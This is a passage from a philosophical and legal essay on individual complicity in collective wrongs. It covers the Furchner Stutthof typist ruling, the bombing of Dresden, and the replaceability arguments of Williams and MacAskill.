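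The judges in Gröning's case said they were not contradicting the 1969 ruling, because they held him responsible for one defined operation and not for everything at Auschwitz. In 2018 the BGH added that belonging to an SS camp unit was not enough by itself for a conviction. Prosecutors had to show what the accused had done and how it had furthered the crime.

### How the typist helped

The trial judges thought Furchner's position was in one way worse than a guard's. A guard was an anonymous member of a large unit, but Hoppe knew his typist and trusted her. He visited her in 1948 or 1949 while he was in hiding.

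The BGH's *Beihilfe zur systematischen Ermordung der europäischen Juden durch Verwaltungstätigkeit in einem Konzentrationslager* (2024) upheld findings that Furchner had helped with the killings in two ways. The first was physical help. The killings at Stutthof were organised and depended on a great deal of paperwork. Someone had to write to Berlin and other camps about transports, order materials for the gassings and issue the commandant's instructions.

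The defence objected that nobody could connect her with a single incriminating letter. Typists at the camp did not initial their work, and other people may have typed some of the letters. The judges replied that she was the only shorthand typist in the office, worked long hours and was never away for long, so she must have handled most of Hoppe's official correspondence. They did not have to consider the purely theoretical possibility that none of the letters she typed had anything to do with murder.

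The inference is sound, but it shows only that she helped with some of the murders. LG Itzehoe had admitted that it could not say which ones, so it relied mainly on the second finding, psychological help. An accomplice gives this kind of help by strengthening the principal's resolve. According to both courts, Furchner did so by being an obedient subordinate on whom Hoppe and his adjutant could depend every day for almost two years.

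This second finding is more open to doubt. *Zur Strafbarkeit einer in einem nationalsozialistischen Konzentrationslager beschäftigten Zivilangestellten* (Brüning, 2025), a commentary by a Kiel law professor and judge, reports an objection by the legal scholar Nikolaus Bosch. He finds it hard to see how anyone could strengthen a decision that someone has already made and does not change. The objection has less force for the gassings, because Furchner had been working at the camp for over a year when they began. But witnesses said that Hoppe was reluctant to carry out gassings at Stutthof because he had no suitable room and foresaw technical difficulties, and nothing suggests that he also doubted whether he could rely on Furchner.

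Brüning leaves this question open because she thinks the physical help is enough. She compares the camp to a clockwork, which stops if any wheel is missing, even one that isn't always turning. In her view, every job in the camp therefore contributed to the killing, however minor it looked. The comparison shows that the camp needed a typist, but this didn't have to be Furchner. Women like her were taking over office jobs from SS men at the time, so other people could have done the typing. Legally, it is enough that she did it. Whether being replaceable would excuse her morally is a separate question, which arises again with Bernard Williams's chemist.

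### What she knew

Furchner said nothing about the charges at her trial, so the judges had to infer from her surroundings what she had known. From her office windows she could see the square where new prisoners waited and part of the route to the gas chamber. Smoke rose constantly from the crematorium, and almost all former staff and prisoners remembered the smell. Another civilian employee, in the camp's construction office, had told an investigating judge in 1954 that the gassing of Jews was common knowledge among the civilian staff, and that anyone who denied knowing was probably lying.

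In the summer of 1944, SS men at Stutthof shot about 300 prisoners in the neck in a room disguised as a doctor's surgery. The court was certain of this but did not convict Furchner of aiding these murders, because it had reasonable doubts about whether she knew of them. The men in charge did not belong to her department, and the shootings needed less of Hoppe's attention. Her typing and the camp were the same for these murders as for the others, so her guilt depended on what she knew.

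### Neutral professional acts

Her lawyers also relied on a doctrine about neutral professional acts, which concerns ordinary work that happens to help a crime. In effect, they argued that typing for a commandant differed little from typing for a bank, because she used the same skills and did the same tasks, and the content of the letters was her employer's business.

The doctrine comes mainly from commercial cases. It protects people like bank clerks and tax advisers, who would have to stop working if they became accomplices whenever a customer turned out to be a criminal. The BGH sets out three rules:

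- If the principal's conduct is aimed exclusively at committing a crime and the helper knows this, the help always counts as complicity. It loses its "everyday character", and the judges treat it as a way of siding with the principal.
- If the principal's conduct is partly legal and the helper contributes only to the legal part, there is no complicity.
- If the helper merely thinks it possible that someone will use the work for a crime, he may usually trust that this will not happen, unless he can see that the risk is very high.

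The judges applied the first rule, holding that Hoppe and his men ran Stutthof for exclusively criminal purposes throughout Furchner's time there. The defence had argued that before mid-1944 the camp merely imprisoned people and made them work. The judges answered that conditions were already deadly and that she knew this from the start. She may have typed a few letters ordering harmless goods, but this did not separate her work as a whole from the murders.

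So knowledge alone is not enough to turn routine work into complicity. Brüning traces the doctrine to the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin, who requires the work to have a criminal meaning as well. If the contribution would still have been useful to the principal had he not been committing the crime, the helper is not an accomplice, even if he is certain that the principal is a criminal. A baker who sells bread to a man he knows to be a burglar is not complicit in the burglaries, because the man would need bread anyway, but a locksmith who knowingly copies the key to a victim's house for the burglar is.

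The result depends on how one describes the principal's activity. Furchner's typing would have been useful to Hoppe without any murders if he was "running an office", but not if he was "running Stutthof", because there was no lawful Stutthof for her to help with. The judges chose the second description, which seems right because the office had no purpose apart from the camp. But few harmful organisations are like this. On the German approach, Kutz's engineer could plausibly say that she contributed only to the consumer side of her company's business, so we would need a different argument to show that she is morally complicit.

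### The cook and the supplier

Verfassungsblog's *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024), a legal commentary published a week after the judgment, credits the ruling with making the limits of neutral help clearer. But the ruling leaves those limits fairly vague for the other people who worked in and around a camp. The BGH said it did not need to decide whether any job in a concentration camp could be neutral.

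The trial judges said that they would have judged Furchner differently if she had been a cleaner in the headquarters building, a medical assistant who treated only staff, or a private assistant who had nothing to do with Hoppe's official work. A cook in the staff canteen would presumably belong with the medical assistant, since guards need both food and medical care to do their work. The difference seems to be that part of the typist's work was helping to organise the murders, while the cook provided something that the staff of any workplace would need.

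Brüning disagrees. She thinks no job in a concentration camp could be neutral, because every job there was part of an organisation whose only purpose was to kill. The law professors Gerhard Werle and Boris Burghardt take a similar view, while Roxin prefers to examine each case. Brüning's rule is simpler, and it does not let people excuse themselves by saying their job was trivial. Taken literally, however, it also condemns the doctor in the 1969 ruling who saved prisoners. It would be better to ask, as the BGH did in Gröning's case, whether the person's work furthered the killing, since a doctor who saves prisoners hinders it.

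Suppliers are harder to judge, because they usually have many customers and purposes of their own. A firm that sold Zyklon B as a pesticide could rely on the everyday character of the sale unless it knew what the camp did with it. Under the BGH's first rule, a firm that sold the camp potatoes or typing paper and knew about the murders seems to be an accomplice, because the camp's purposes were exclusively criminal. But the doctrine exists to protect people who would have done the same for anyone.

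The Itzehoe judgment mentions two real examples. One is a witness who had worked for the firm that built the camp's roads. She told a prosecutor in 1953 that the crematorium chimney smoked day and night and that the smell spread over her whole village. The other is Furchner's former employer, the bank, which lent money to an SS company that used forced labour at Stutthof. The judges do not suggest that Furchner handled any of those loans. But if a colleague at the bank had typed the loan letters and known about the forced labour, the comparison between the two jobs would be a reason to worry about the bank rather than to acquit Furchner.

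### Whether the law punishes the wrong people

Some German scholars think that rulings like these reverse the proper order of responsibility. Bernd Schünemann and Luís Greco invoke the saying that "the little ones" get hanged, and argue that the courts blame subordinates for what only their superiors made possible. The complaint has some merit. In 1957 a court in Bochum convicted Hoppe only as an accomplice, to the murder of several hundred people, and sentenced him to nine years. In 2024 the BGH treated him as a principal and his typist as an accomplice to more than 10,000 murders.

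Brüning answers that the court blamed Furchner only for her own contribution to the camp's operation, not for creating it, and that the courts' failure to punish the powerful properly is no reason to excuse the others. Her answer is convincing on the question of guilt, and the sentence did reflect the difference between Furchner and Hoppe. But the complaint also has a practical side, because prosecutors had questioned Furchner as a witness in 1954, 1964 and 1982 without charging her, and by the time the law changed, the people with more authority were dead.

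Brüning also criticises how the BGH dealt with its own precedent. The panel that heard Furchner's appeal said the 1969 ruling was no longer decisive, without saying whether it had been wrong. German law has a procedure for resolving such conflicts between panels, but it takes time, and Furchner was 99.

### Youth, power and the chance to leave

LG Itzehoe held that Furchner's low rank and lack of discretion affected only her sentence, not whether she was an accomplice. Most of the arguments in her favour based on her youth also affected only the sentence. The judges could not tell, 77 years later, how mature she had been at 18, so they gave her the benefit of the doubt and applied juvenile law. They also took into account that she had grown up under Nazi rule, that the older SS men around her could easily influence her, and that their trust probably flattered her. An adult would have faced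 three to fifteen years in prison.

A moral judgement can weigh guilt and excuses together instead of settling guilt first. Someone might think that an 18-year-old with Furchner's upbringing was hardly to blame for taking the job, but became more to blame each month as she learned what it involved. A criminal court can reflect this only roughly, through the length of a single sentence.

Her upbringing raises the harder question of whether she knew the killings were wrong. The judges were sure she did, because they thought no ideology could have hidden the injustice of such extreme suffering from a young woman of normal intelligence. Yet elsewhere they allow that she may have agreed with the camp's leaders about how to treat prisoners. They could still convict her, since a person who approves of murder knows she is helping with it. But if she sincerely approved because adults had taught her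 to since she was seven, those adults share the moral blame. Her silence at the trial makes it impossible to know whether she did.

Her lack of power also limits what we can blame her for. She could not have closed the camp, and there is no evidence that she could have saved anyone by refusing to type. But she did control whether she stayed. The judges found that she could have resigned at any time without danger, though she would have lost some income or been unemployed for a while. Her employment formally rested on a wartime labour obligation, but it also required a contract that she had to accept freely. Other women in similar jobs had asked for transfers after a short time and suffered no harm. Her position was therefore easier than that of the policemen in Kitterman's study, who had to refuse a direct order to shoot.

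The judges treated this as the answer to a defence of duress. It is also the most serious moral point against her, because it does not depend on how important her typing was. If she could have left with little hardship, she was wrong to keep playing even a small part in so great a wrong. Her youth helps to explain why she accepted the job in 1943, but it is a weaker explanation of why she fled west with the commandant's staff in April 1945 and worked with them at another concentration camp until the war ended.

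## The bombing of Dresden: when no single contribution matters

Christopher Kutz thinks the people killed in the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 would have died even if any one of the airmen had not taken part. If he is right, the rule that people answer only for the difference they make clears every one of those airmen. The judges who convicted Irmgard Furchner did not have to ask whether Stutthof's victims would have died without her typing.

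### The raid

On the night of 13 February the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent 796 Lancasters and 9 Mosquitoes to Dresden in two waves, three hours apart. They dropped 1,478 tons of high explosive and 1,182 tons of incendiary bombs and started a firestorm, according to the RAF Museum's *On This Day In History*. American bombers followed, 311 the next day and 211 the day after. A Lancaster normally carried seven men, so about 5,600 airmen flew in the British raid. Thousands more planned it, loaded the bombs or serviced the aircraft.

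Kutz uses larger numbers in the talk that Levine describes, where 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crewmen killed 35,000 civilians in one night. Other claims range from 20,000 deaths to a million, and DW traces a figure of 250,000 to right-wing extremists. The most careful count comes from a commission of historians that the city appointed in 2004. The City of Dresden's *Dresden historical commission publishes final report* (2015) describes how they gathered almost 60,000 records and calculated the death toll in two independent ways, from the recovery and burial of bodies and from register office files. They concluded that the raids of 13 to 15 February killed up to 25,000 people. Kutz's argument works equally well with either set of numbers.

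His main factual claim is that exactly as many people would have died if 999 bombers had flown instead of 1,000. Nobody can check this, but something like it is plausible. *Dresden 13/14th February 1945*, a squadron-history page, records that one crew turned back that night because their airspeed indicator had failed, and dropped their bombs in the sea. Two other aircraft collided shortly after take-off. Dresden would probably not have suffered noticeably more if all three had arrived. A single crewman who reported sick would have mattered even less, since someone else could have taken his seat. Replacement is a separate issue, though, and belongs with the case of George the chemist.

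Kutz calls the two halves of the cog's premise the Individual Difference Principle and the Control Principle. Any of the 5,600 airmen could say that he made no difference to the outcome and had no control over it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes a forward-looking version called the inefficacy argument. On this argument, if one act of a harmful kind will make no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to refrain from it. An airman could therefore have concluded before take-off that the fate of Dresden gave him no reason to stay at home.

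The rule does not clear everybody. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had suggested Dresden as a target. Churchill had pressed his air minister about bombing large cities in eastern Germany, and the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff told Harris to go ahead after a Soviet general asked for attacks on communication centres. Perhaps one or two of these men could have prevented the raid. Someone might accept a rule that holds only a few commanders responsible, especially since the crews were under orders, in great danger, and fighting Nazi Germany. Kutz's example assumes that the raid was wrong, but a reader who thinks it was justified can substitute another wrong that thousands of people commit together.

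But the rule does not clear the crews for any of these reasons. If every man aboard had volunteered because he wanted to kill as many civilians as possible, each could still say that the same people would have died without him, and the rule would clear him too.

### Adding up small harms

One way to keep the rule is to argue that each airman did make a difference, but only a very small one. The philosopher Jonathan Glover defends this way of counting with a story about bandits in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay. A hundred armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of a hundred unarmed villagers, so each has plainly harmed somebody. A week later they plan to do it again, but some of them have developed moral doubts. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and nobody notices the loss of one, so at one bandit's suggestion, each of them takes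 a single bean from every bowl.

The villagers go as hungry as before, and each bandit still gets a hundred beans. But if a loss that nobody notices counts as no loss, no bandit has harmed anyone. Glover concludes that we should count such a harm as a fraction of a noticeable one, and calls this the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to make a noticeable difference, I have done a hundredth of the harm. Each bandit has done a small fraction of a harm to each of a hundred villagers, and the fractions add up to one stolen lunch.

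Glover applies the principle only to harms that come in degrees. If I use an electric heater during a power shortage, I may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, and each person who does the same lengthens it further. An election is either won or lost, so he does not apply the principle to votes that are not pivotal.

Death is all or nothing, like the result of an election, whereas the harm of a blackout comes in degrees. An extra Lancaster might make a fire slightly hotter, but each person in it either dies or survives. Under Glover's principle, the extra crew is not responsible for any deaths if the other aircraft would have killed exactly the same people.

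But the crew do need that strong claim and cannot rely on the size of the raid. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains what Glover calls a size illusion. Because my donation will not end a famine, I come to think that it will make no significant difference to anyone, when it might save somebody's life. Twenty-five thousand deaths divided among 796 Lancasters is about 31 for each aircraft. A crew whose bombs killed even one person who would otherwise have lived did something terrible, however small their share of the total.

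Dividing the deaths among the participants, which would give each British airman four or five, does not measure the effect of what each one did. Shelly Kagan (2011) explains the problem in *Do I Make a Difference?*. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, and four of them would have been enough. Dividing the total credits each of them with five lives, so the fifth rescuer seems justified in joining in even if she could have saved someone else instead, who now dies.

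### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a more extreme version of the bandits example. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument attached to that victim. No single turn changes the pain noticeably, but after a thousand turns it is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks that each acts as wrongly as he did in the old days.

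He gives two explanations. The simpler one, which resembles Glover's, is that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer therefore adds a little to a thousand people's suffering and inflicts the same total as before.

Parfit uses another example to argue that pain can lessen without the sufferer noticing. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men with painful thirst will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Suppose a hundred pints are already in the cart, and a change nobody notices cannot make thirst less painful. Then the next pint relieves no one, nor does the one after it, and so on until all thousand pints are in. Drinking a whole pint would then relieve a man's thirst no more than drinking a tenth of one, which is absurd.

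Parfit accepts this explanation but does not want to rely on it because of a case he calls the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button, knowing that nobody will notice the difference and that he is not acting as part of a group. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree. If they are right, the tiny additions of pain cannot be what makes the Harmless Torturers' acts wrong, because the Single Torturer adds the same amounts.

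Parfit therefore prefers to appeal to what the torturers do together. An act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. His conditions include that each person knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will act. The same idea covers a murder in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him.

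Parfit's idea of a set of acts suits Dresden much better than the principle of divisibility does, because it allows that a crew may have added nothing to the number of deaths. But his discussion of the water cart raises a difficulty. Suppose the cart is full when you arrive with another pint, so that adding yours would make a pint overflow. Parfit says that you have no moral reason to contribute, since you know that the group of givers is already large enough. He states this only for benefits. If the same reasoning applied to harms, an airman who knew that the raid was already large enough to destroy the city would have no moral reason to stay out of it. Every airman knew roughly how big the raid was, so this might excuse them all. Most people would say that an unnecessary killer is in a worse position than an unnecessary benefactor, but the idea of a set of acts does not explain why.

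Kagan has a related doubt. Even if the crews as a group had a duty not to burn the city, we would still need to know whether each airman inherits that duty, and what he should do if it conflicts with his own duties.

### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan wants to condemn acts like these by their results alone, without any appeal to groups. His main example is a supermarket where the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25. Most purchases seem to change nothing, but any one of them has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. The customer should therefore expect to cause one chicken's worth of suffering, which Kagan assumes is greater than what she gains by eating a factory-farmed chicken. She need not know how large the crate is, because if it held 100 birds, she would have a 1 in 100 chance of triggering harm to 100, and the expected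 harm would be the same.

This is slightly too simple. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. That includes the fiftieth customer, whose purchase set off the second order, because the next customer would have set it off instead. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, the second crate depends on each purchase. So the customer's purchase matters only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. As she has no idea what the total will be, her chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25.

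The calculation works only if one more act makes a noticeable difference at some point, and the Harmless Torturers are supposed to be a case where it never does. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. He imagines asking the victim "Are you in pain?" with no switches turned, then with one, with two, and so on up to a thousand. The victim would say no at the beginning and yes at the end. If no two neighbouring states felt different, his answer could never change. So at least one switch must change how he feels, though the change may be so slight that he reports discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten.

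The philosopher Julia Nefsky does not accept this proof in her reply to Kagan. "Pain" is a vague word, and a person forced to answer a long series of such questions has to switch from no to yes somewhere. The switch may show only that he had to draw a line, just as someone adding grains of sand must eventually call the pile a heap. This seems right to me about how people use vague words, but it is a bigger problem for Kagan's argument about torture than for his argument about Dresden, where people either died or survived.

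### The risk over Dresden

If the raid was wrong, Kagan's reasoning implies that each airman acted wrongly, because he could not be sure that his aircraft was superfluous. He risked killing people who would otherwise have survived, and perhaps ran a tiny risk that his bombs would turn separate fires into a firestorm. So the rule about making a difference can still hold if it also covers the differences a person risks making.

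In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) argues that this reply fails because it assumes that the expected effect of one act is about the same as the average effect of all such acts, when it is often much smaller. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers keep reserves, so a single purchase may have far less than a 1 in 25 chance of affecting a farm. The customer's modest pleasure could then outweigh the expected harm of her purchase.

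Kagan allows an exception for people with special information. If a reliable caller tells the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, she knows that hers will be the sixty-seventh and that buying it will change nothing. Kagan says that, side effects aside, a consequentialist has no objection to her buying it.

An airman was somewhere between these two customers. If commanders send many more aircraft than a firestorm needs, each crew should expect to add fewer deaths than the average per crew. Crews in the second wave, who arrived three hours after the first, could perhaps tell themselves that the worst had already happened. On Kagan's view, then, taking part becomes less wrong as the raid gets bigger, and an airman could improve his moral position by persuading other crews to join. This strange result suggests that the risk of making a difference is at most part of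 what made joining the raid wrong.

### Doing one's part

Kutz accepts the airman's facts but rejects the rule. He replaces it with the Complicity Principle, under which anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others commit is accountable for that wrong, "independently of the actual difference" he makes.

The principle depends on participatory intention, a person's intention to do her part in something a group does together. Pauer-Studer explains it with Kutz's example of a picnic. I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, each of us intending to contribute to our picnic. Afterwards I can say "We had a picnic", although I cannot say that I had one by myself. Kutz calls this inclusive authorship, in contrast to the exclusive authorship of what a person does alone. My purpose connects me to the picnic regardless of how much of it I caused.

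The airmen fit this account well, because they knew what they were doing together. Taylor's *Dresden* (2005) reports that briefing officers described the city as "by far the largest unbombed built-up area the enemy has got" and mentioned the refugees pouring into the region. The IBCC Digital Archive's *Bomb aimers briefing 13 February 1945* (1945) records the objective as "to burn an enemy industrial area". A navigator or a wireless operator released no bombs, but his work made sense only as part of burning the city. One wireless operator wrote in his diary that he felt very sorry for the people of Dresden. On Kutz's account, he was right to feel some connection with them, and calculating how many of them his own aircraft had killed would not have helped him.

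Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats a participatory intention as enough to make someone accountable "in some form". What that person owes, and how others should respond, depends on their position. The Complicity Principle does not imply that a wireless operator deserves the same blame as Harris.

### The engineer and the pacifist

Most people who call themselves cogs are never briefed on a plan to burn a city. Kutz gives the example of an engineer at a company that makes land mines, who may dislike the mines and say that she has never intended to help make them. Kutz replies that her constant work with the rest of the company is enough for us to ascribe to her an intention to take part in what it does.

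His other example is Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on research funded by the US Defense Department. The military will probably use the technology she studies in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, and that she cooperates with her fellow researchers and not with the department. Kutz thinks that her work is not "functionally intelligible" on this description, because explaining what she does requires ascribing to her an intention directed at the department's goal. He also doubts that she can psychologically sustain such a narrow description, and thinks the best explanation for her disclaimer is that she already accepts that she is implicated.

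This is less convincing than his account of the airmen. Curiosity about the technology and a wish to publish papers seem enough to explain Miriam's work. Her disclaimer suggests that she knows the department's goal, but she can know it without sharing it. A postman knows that some of the letters he delivers are fraudulent, but he does not intend to take part in fraud. If Miriam has done something wrong, it may be because she knowingly helped to develop weapons, in which case her participatory intention adds little.

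Pauer-Studer objects to the method itself. An action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, and people who expect blame tend to choose a flattering description. Kutz cannot leave the choice to Miriam, so he asks whether she could psychologically sustain her description. But some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain, and if complicity depended on strain, they would escape it by deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer notes that Kutz agrees that self-deception should not excuse anyone, and argues that he therefore needs a standard outside the person's psychology. She looks for one in the rules of the person's professional role, and develops her account through the case of Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS.

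She finds a second problem in the phrase "functionally intelligible". Functionalism, as Kutz uses it, defines an intention by what causes it and what it causes. But he introduced participatory intentions to connect people with harms by something other than causation.

These objections do not affect the Dresden case, since nobody aboard a Lancaster could plausibly have described the flight as anything but a bombing raid. They matter for large organisations with mixed purposes, where an employee can honestly describe her work in several ways and where people are most likely to say that they are only cogs.

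### The crew that turned back

John Gardner makes the opposite objection, that intention alone is not enough for complicity. In his example of a burglar who borrows tools, the lender is complicit only if the tools helped. Gregory Mellema likewise holds in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) that an accomplice must perform a contributing action.

Gardner and Kutz can agree about the crews who reached Dresden, because their bombs contributed to the fire even if other bombs would have been enough. The crew whose airspeed indicator failed is a harder case. They had heard the same kind of briefing as the other crews, shared their intention, and set out for the same city, but their bombs fell into the sea. It is natural to count them as participants on Kutz's principle, whereas on Gardner's view they tried to contribute to the destruction of Dresden and failed.

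Gardner seems to be right about what the crew that turned back should answer for. They may have been no better than the men who flew on, and if joining the raid was wrong, they did wrong by setting out. But if a survivor asked them why they had burned her street, they could truthfully say that they had not. Levine, defending Kutz against a review by Gardner, points out that Kutz recognises a special accountability for people who directly cause harm and treats complicity as an additional layer. This explains why a crew whose bombs hit a shelter has more to answer for than the crew that turned back, but not why the crew that turned back should answer for the deaths at all.

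Anyone who follows Gardner has to explain how an act can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it. A different philosopher, Molly Gardner, defends this possibility in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences* with the example of a useful new technology that leaves a dangerous chemical behind. If fewer than 25,000 people use it, it harms nobody. If between 25,000 and 50,000 do, it will give 1,000 people cancer in the distant future. You know that 36,703 other people will use it, so your choice will not change the number of cancers. She thinks you still have a reason not to use it, because the reason depends on whether your act is a cause of a harm, not on whether people would be better off without your act.

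She compares causes with mere conditions. A match needs oxygen to light, but in ordinary circumstances striking it causes the flame and the oxygen does not. The comparison helps to show that an effect can depend on something that does not cause it. It doesn't prove that the last of 36,704 users is a cause of the cancers, and she does not commit to a particular theory of causation. Thompson's test, taken from Hart and Honoré, is more helpful here. A bomber counts as a cause if the fire would have needed it had the other bombers, which were enough on their own, not been there. Most of the aircraft over Dresden would probably pass this test.

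Nefsky makes a similar demand of views like Kutz's. Some philosophers grant that your act will make no difference and look elsewhere for a reason against it, such as fairness or participation. She thinks they concede too much. If your act could do nothing towards the harm, it is hard to see why the harm gives you a reason not to join in. In the later *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, she argues that an act can have instrumental significance by helping to bring about an outcome, even if it makes no difference to that outcome. On this view, an airman's refusal could have helped to prevent the firestorm as long as it was still possible that too few crews would fly. That possibility was remote on the afternoon of 13 February. But Nefsky is asking what someone has reason to do beforehand. An airman who had no useful way to refuse might still owe the survivors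 something afterwards.

### How many people took part

The Complicity Principle can cover a great many people, as Skerker complained. Levine thinks I have a moral problem if I choose to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people, even if I had no reason to know about the negligence. Brian Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen the principle to people who participate knowingly, even if they don't share the group's purpose or cause any of the harm. In the case of Dresden, this wider principle might cover mechanics, weather forecasters and the cooks who fed the crews.

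It also leaves out people we might expect it to include. Kutz (2000) admits in *Problematic Accountability* that the account does not cover individual polluters in the usual way, because they do not intend to take part in a collective act of pollution. Levine raises the case of drivers on the Washington Beltway, where nearly everyone goes too fast and at least one person dies every day. An average driver adds no danger, and would make the road slightly more dangerous by slowing down. The drivers have no common project to participate in. It would be odd if an innocent shareholder had more to answer for than someone who knowingly pollutes, just because the shareholder joined something.

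In his dissertation, *Complicity*, Kutz allows accountability to vary with psychological identification, choice and power, which meets part of Skerker's complaint. This would distinguish a commander from a conscript, and an eager volunteer from a reluctant one. It does not obviously distinguish a keen bomb aimer from an equally keen cook at the airfield, neither of whom had a say in the target. The natural explanation of the difference between them is that the bomb aimer did much more to burn the city, but the Complicity Principle was meant to show that the airmen were accountable without relying on what each had caused.

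## George the chemist: if I refuse, someone else will do it

The force that bombed Dresden was big enough without any one of its crews. Someone deciding whether to take a job in a harmful organisation is usually in a different position, because the employer has only one post to fill. She may say that if she turns it down, the next candidate will accept and the harm will be the same. The best-known discussion of this claim is about a fictional chemist called George.

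George appears in *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's happiness.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. Poor health rules out some jobs. His wife has to go out to work, and the strain on the family is damaging their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes this kind of warfare. The older man is not too keen on it himself, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He also knows that the post would then go to a man of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.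 He is offering to help partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

The older chemist claims that someone else would do the work and that the replacement would do more of it than George. If only the first claim is true, George's refusal makes no difference to anyone the weapons might kill and leaves his children worse off. If the second is also true, his refusal also puts those people in slightly greater danger.

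### Why Williams thinks George can refuse

Williams says that a utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. He thinks the answer is wrong, and uses a second case to explain why. A botanist called Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, but that the answer should not seem obvious.

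Both utilitarian answers depend on what Williams calls negative responsibility: if I know that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, I am responsible for that outcome if I refuse. George would therefore be responsible for the zealous chemist's research if he refused the job. Williams objects that this ignores the other man's role. Pedro's shooting is an outcome of Jim's refusal in the weak sense that it would not have happened otherwise, but Jim does not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

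Williams bases his argument on people's commitments. He doesn't rely on the difference between acting and standing by, which he thinks is too unclear to settle cases this hard, and he wouldn't let Jim say that the shooting was none of his business. People cannot be happy by pursuing happiness alone, he says, and have to care about something else, such as a person, a career or a cause like the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian can welcome such commitments. But when George has to decide, she must count his commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and tell him to drop it if the total comes out better that way. The total depends largely on what other people want to do, so George, who cares deeply about getting rid of these weapons, has to help make them because another man is keen on them. Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of anyone. It cuts George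 off from his own reasons for acting, which is what Williams means by an attack on his integrity.

Integrity in this sense is different from peace of mind. A utilitarian might hope to justify George's refusal by counting how wretched he would feel in the laboratory. Williams replies that if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, George's guilt is mistaken by those standards, and it would be odd to give it much weight. He imagines a society in which most people hate the mere presence of a harmless minority. If their discomfort counts, it might justify removing the minority, so a utilitarian had better ignore discomfort that comes from moral views she considers irrational, including George's.

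Williams says that his argument does not by itself solve such dilemmas. He does not claim that consequences are irrelevant, or that nobody may do something terrible to prevent worse, since he thinks Jim probably should. He also does not show that working in the laboratory is wrong. George's reason to refuse comes from his own commitment, which the zealous chemist does not share, so the zealous chemist could take the job and do it well with his integrity intact. Anyone who uses George's case against the cog argument also needs to address the case of the zealous chemist.

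Glover, whose essay opens with a scientist in much the same position as George, thinks Williams makes too much of integrity. A man who feels revulsion at animal experiments may decide, after considering their medical benefits, that his first reaction was excessive. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday and rightly ignore the feeling. Neither has lost his integrity. Glover also asks who is harmed when someone keeps his hands clean. He would admire a man in Jim's place who said he couldn't do it, though he would think a good trait had too strong a hold on him. He has less patience with a man who concludes from Williams's article that he should preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

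The complaint is stronger against Jim than against George. If Jim refuses, nineteen people in front of him will die who would otherwise have lived. George's refusal slightly increases the danger that unknown people face from weapons that may never be used.

### MacAskill's engineer

William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) is mainly about people who have no commitment like George's. MacAskill, a philosopher, co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good. He argues that it is often ethically better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job and give much of the pay to charity than to do the same in a less lucrative job that nobody objects to. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to make that choice.

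The obvious objection is that controversial jobs harm people, and that we may not harm some people to help others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. MacAskill answers with the case of Sophie, who could earn most as an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company adds to the world's carbon dioxide and so harms everyone a little. But if Sophie turns the job down, someone else will take it, and there is no reason to think that her replacement will cause less carbon dioxide than she would. She may even cause slightly less, because she cares about the climate and the typical petroleum engineer, MacAskill assumes, does not. She also gives away money that her replacement would have kept, so her taking the job makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

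MacAskill imagines asking the worst-off people in the world what Sophie should do. If they were well informed, he says, every one of them would ask her to take the job, since it gives them some chance of a benefit and no risk of a loss. He therefore thinks she is like Jim and unlike the surgeon, whose victim would certainly object. For this comparison to hold, the job must be in the interests of everyone Sophie is supposedly harming, not just reduce the total harm.

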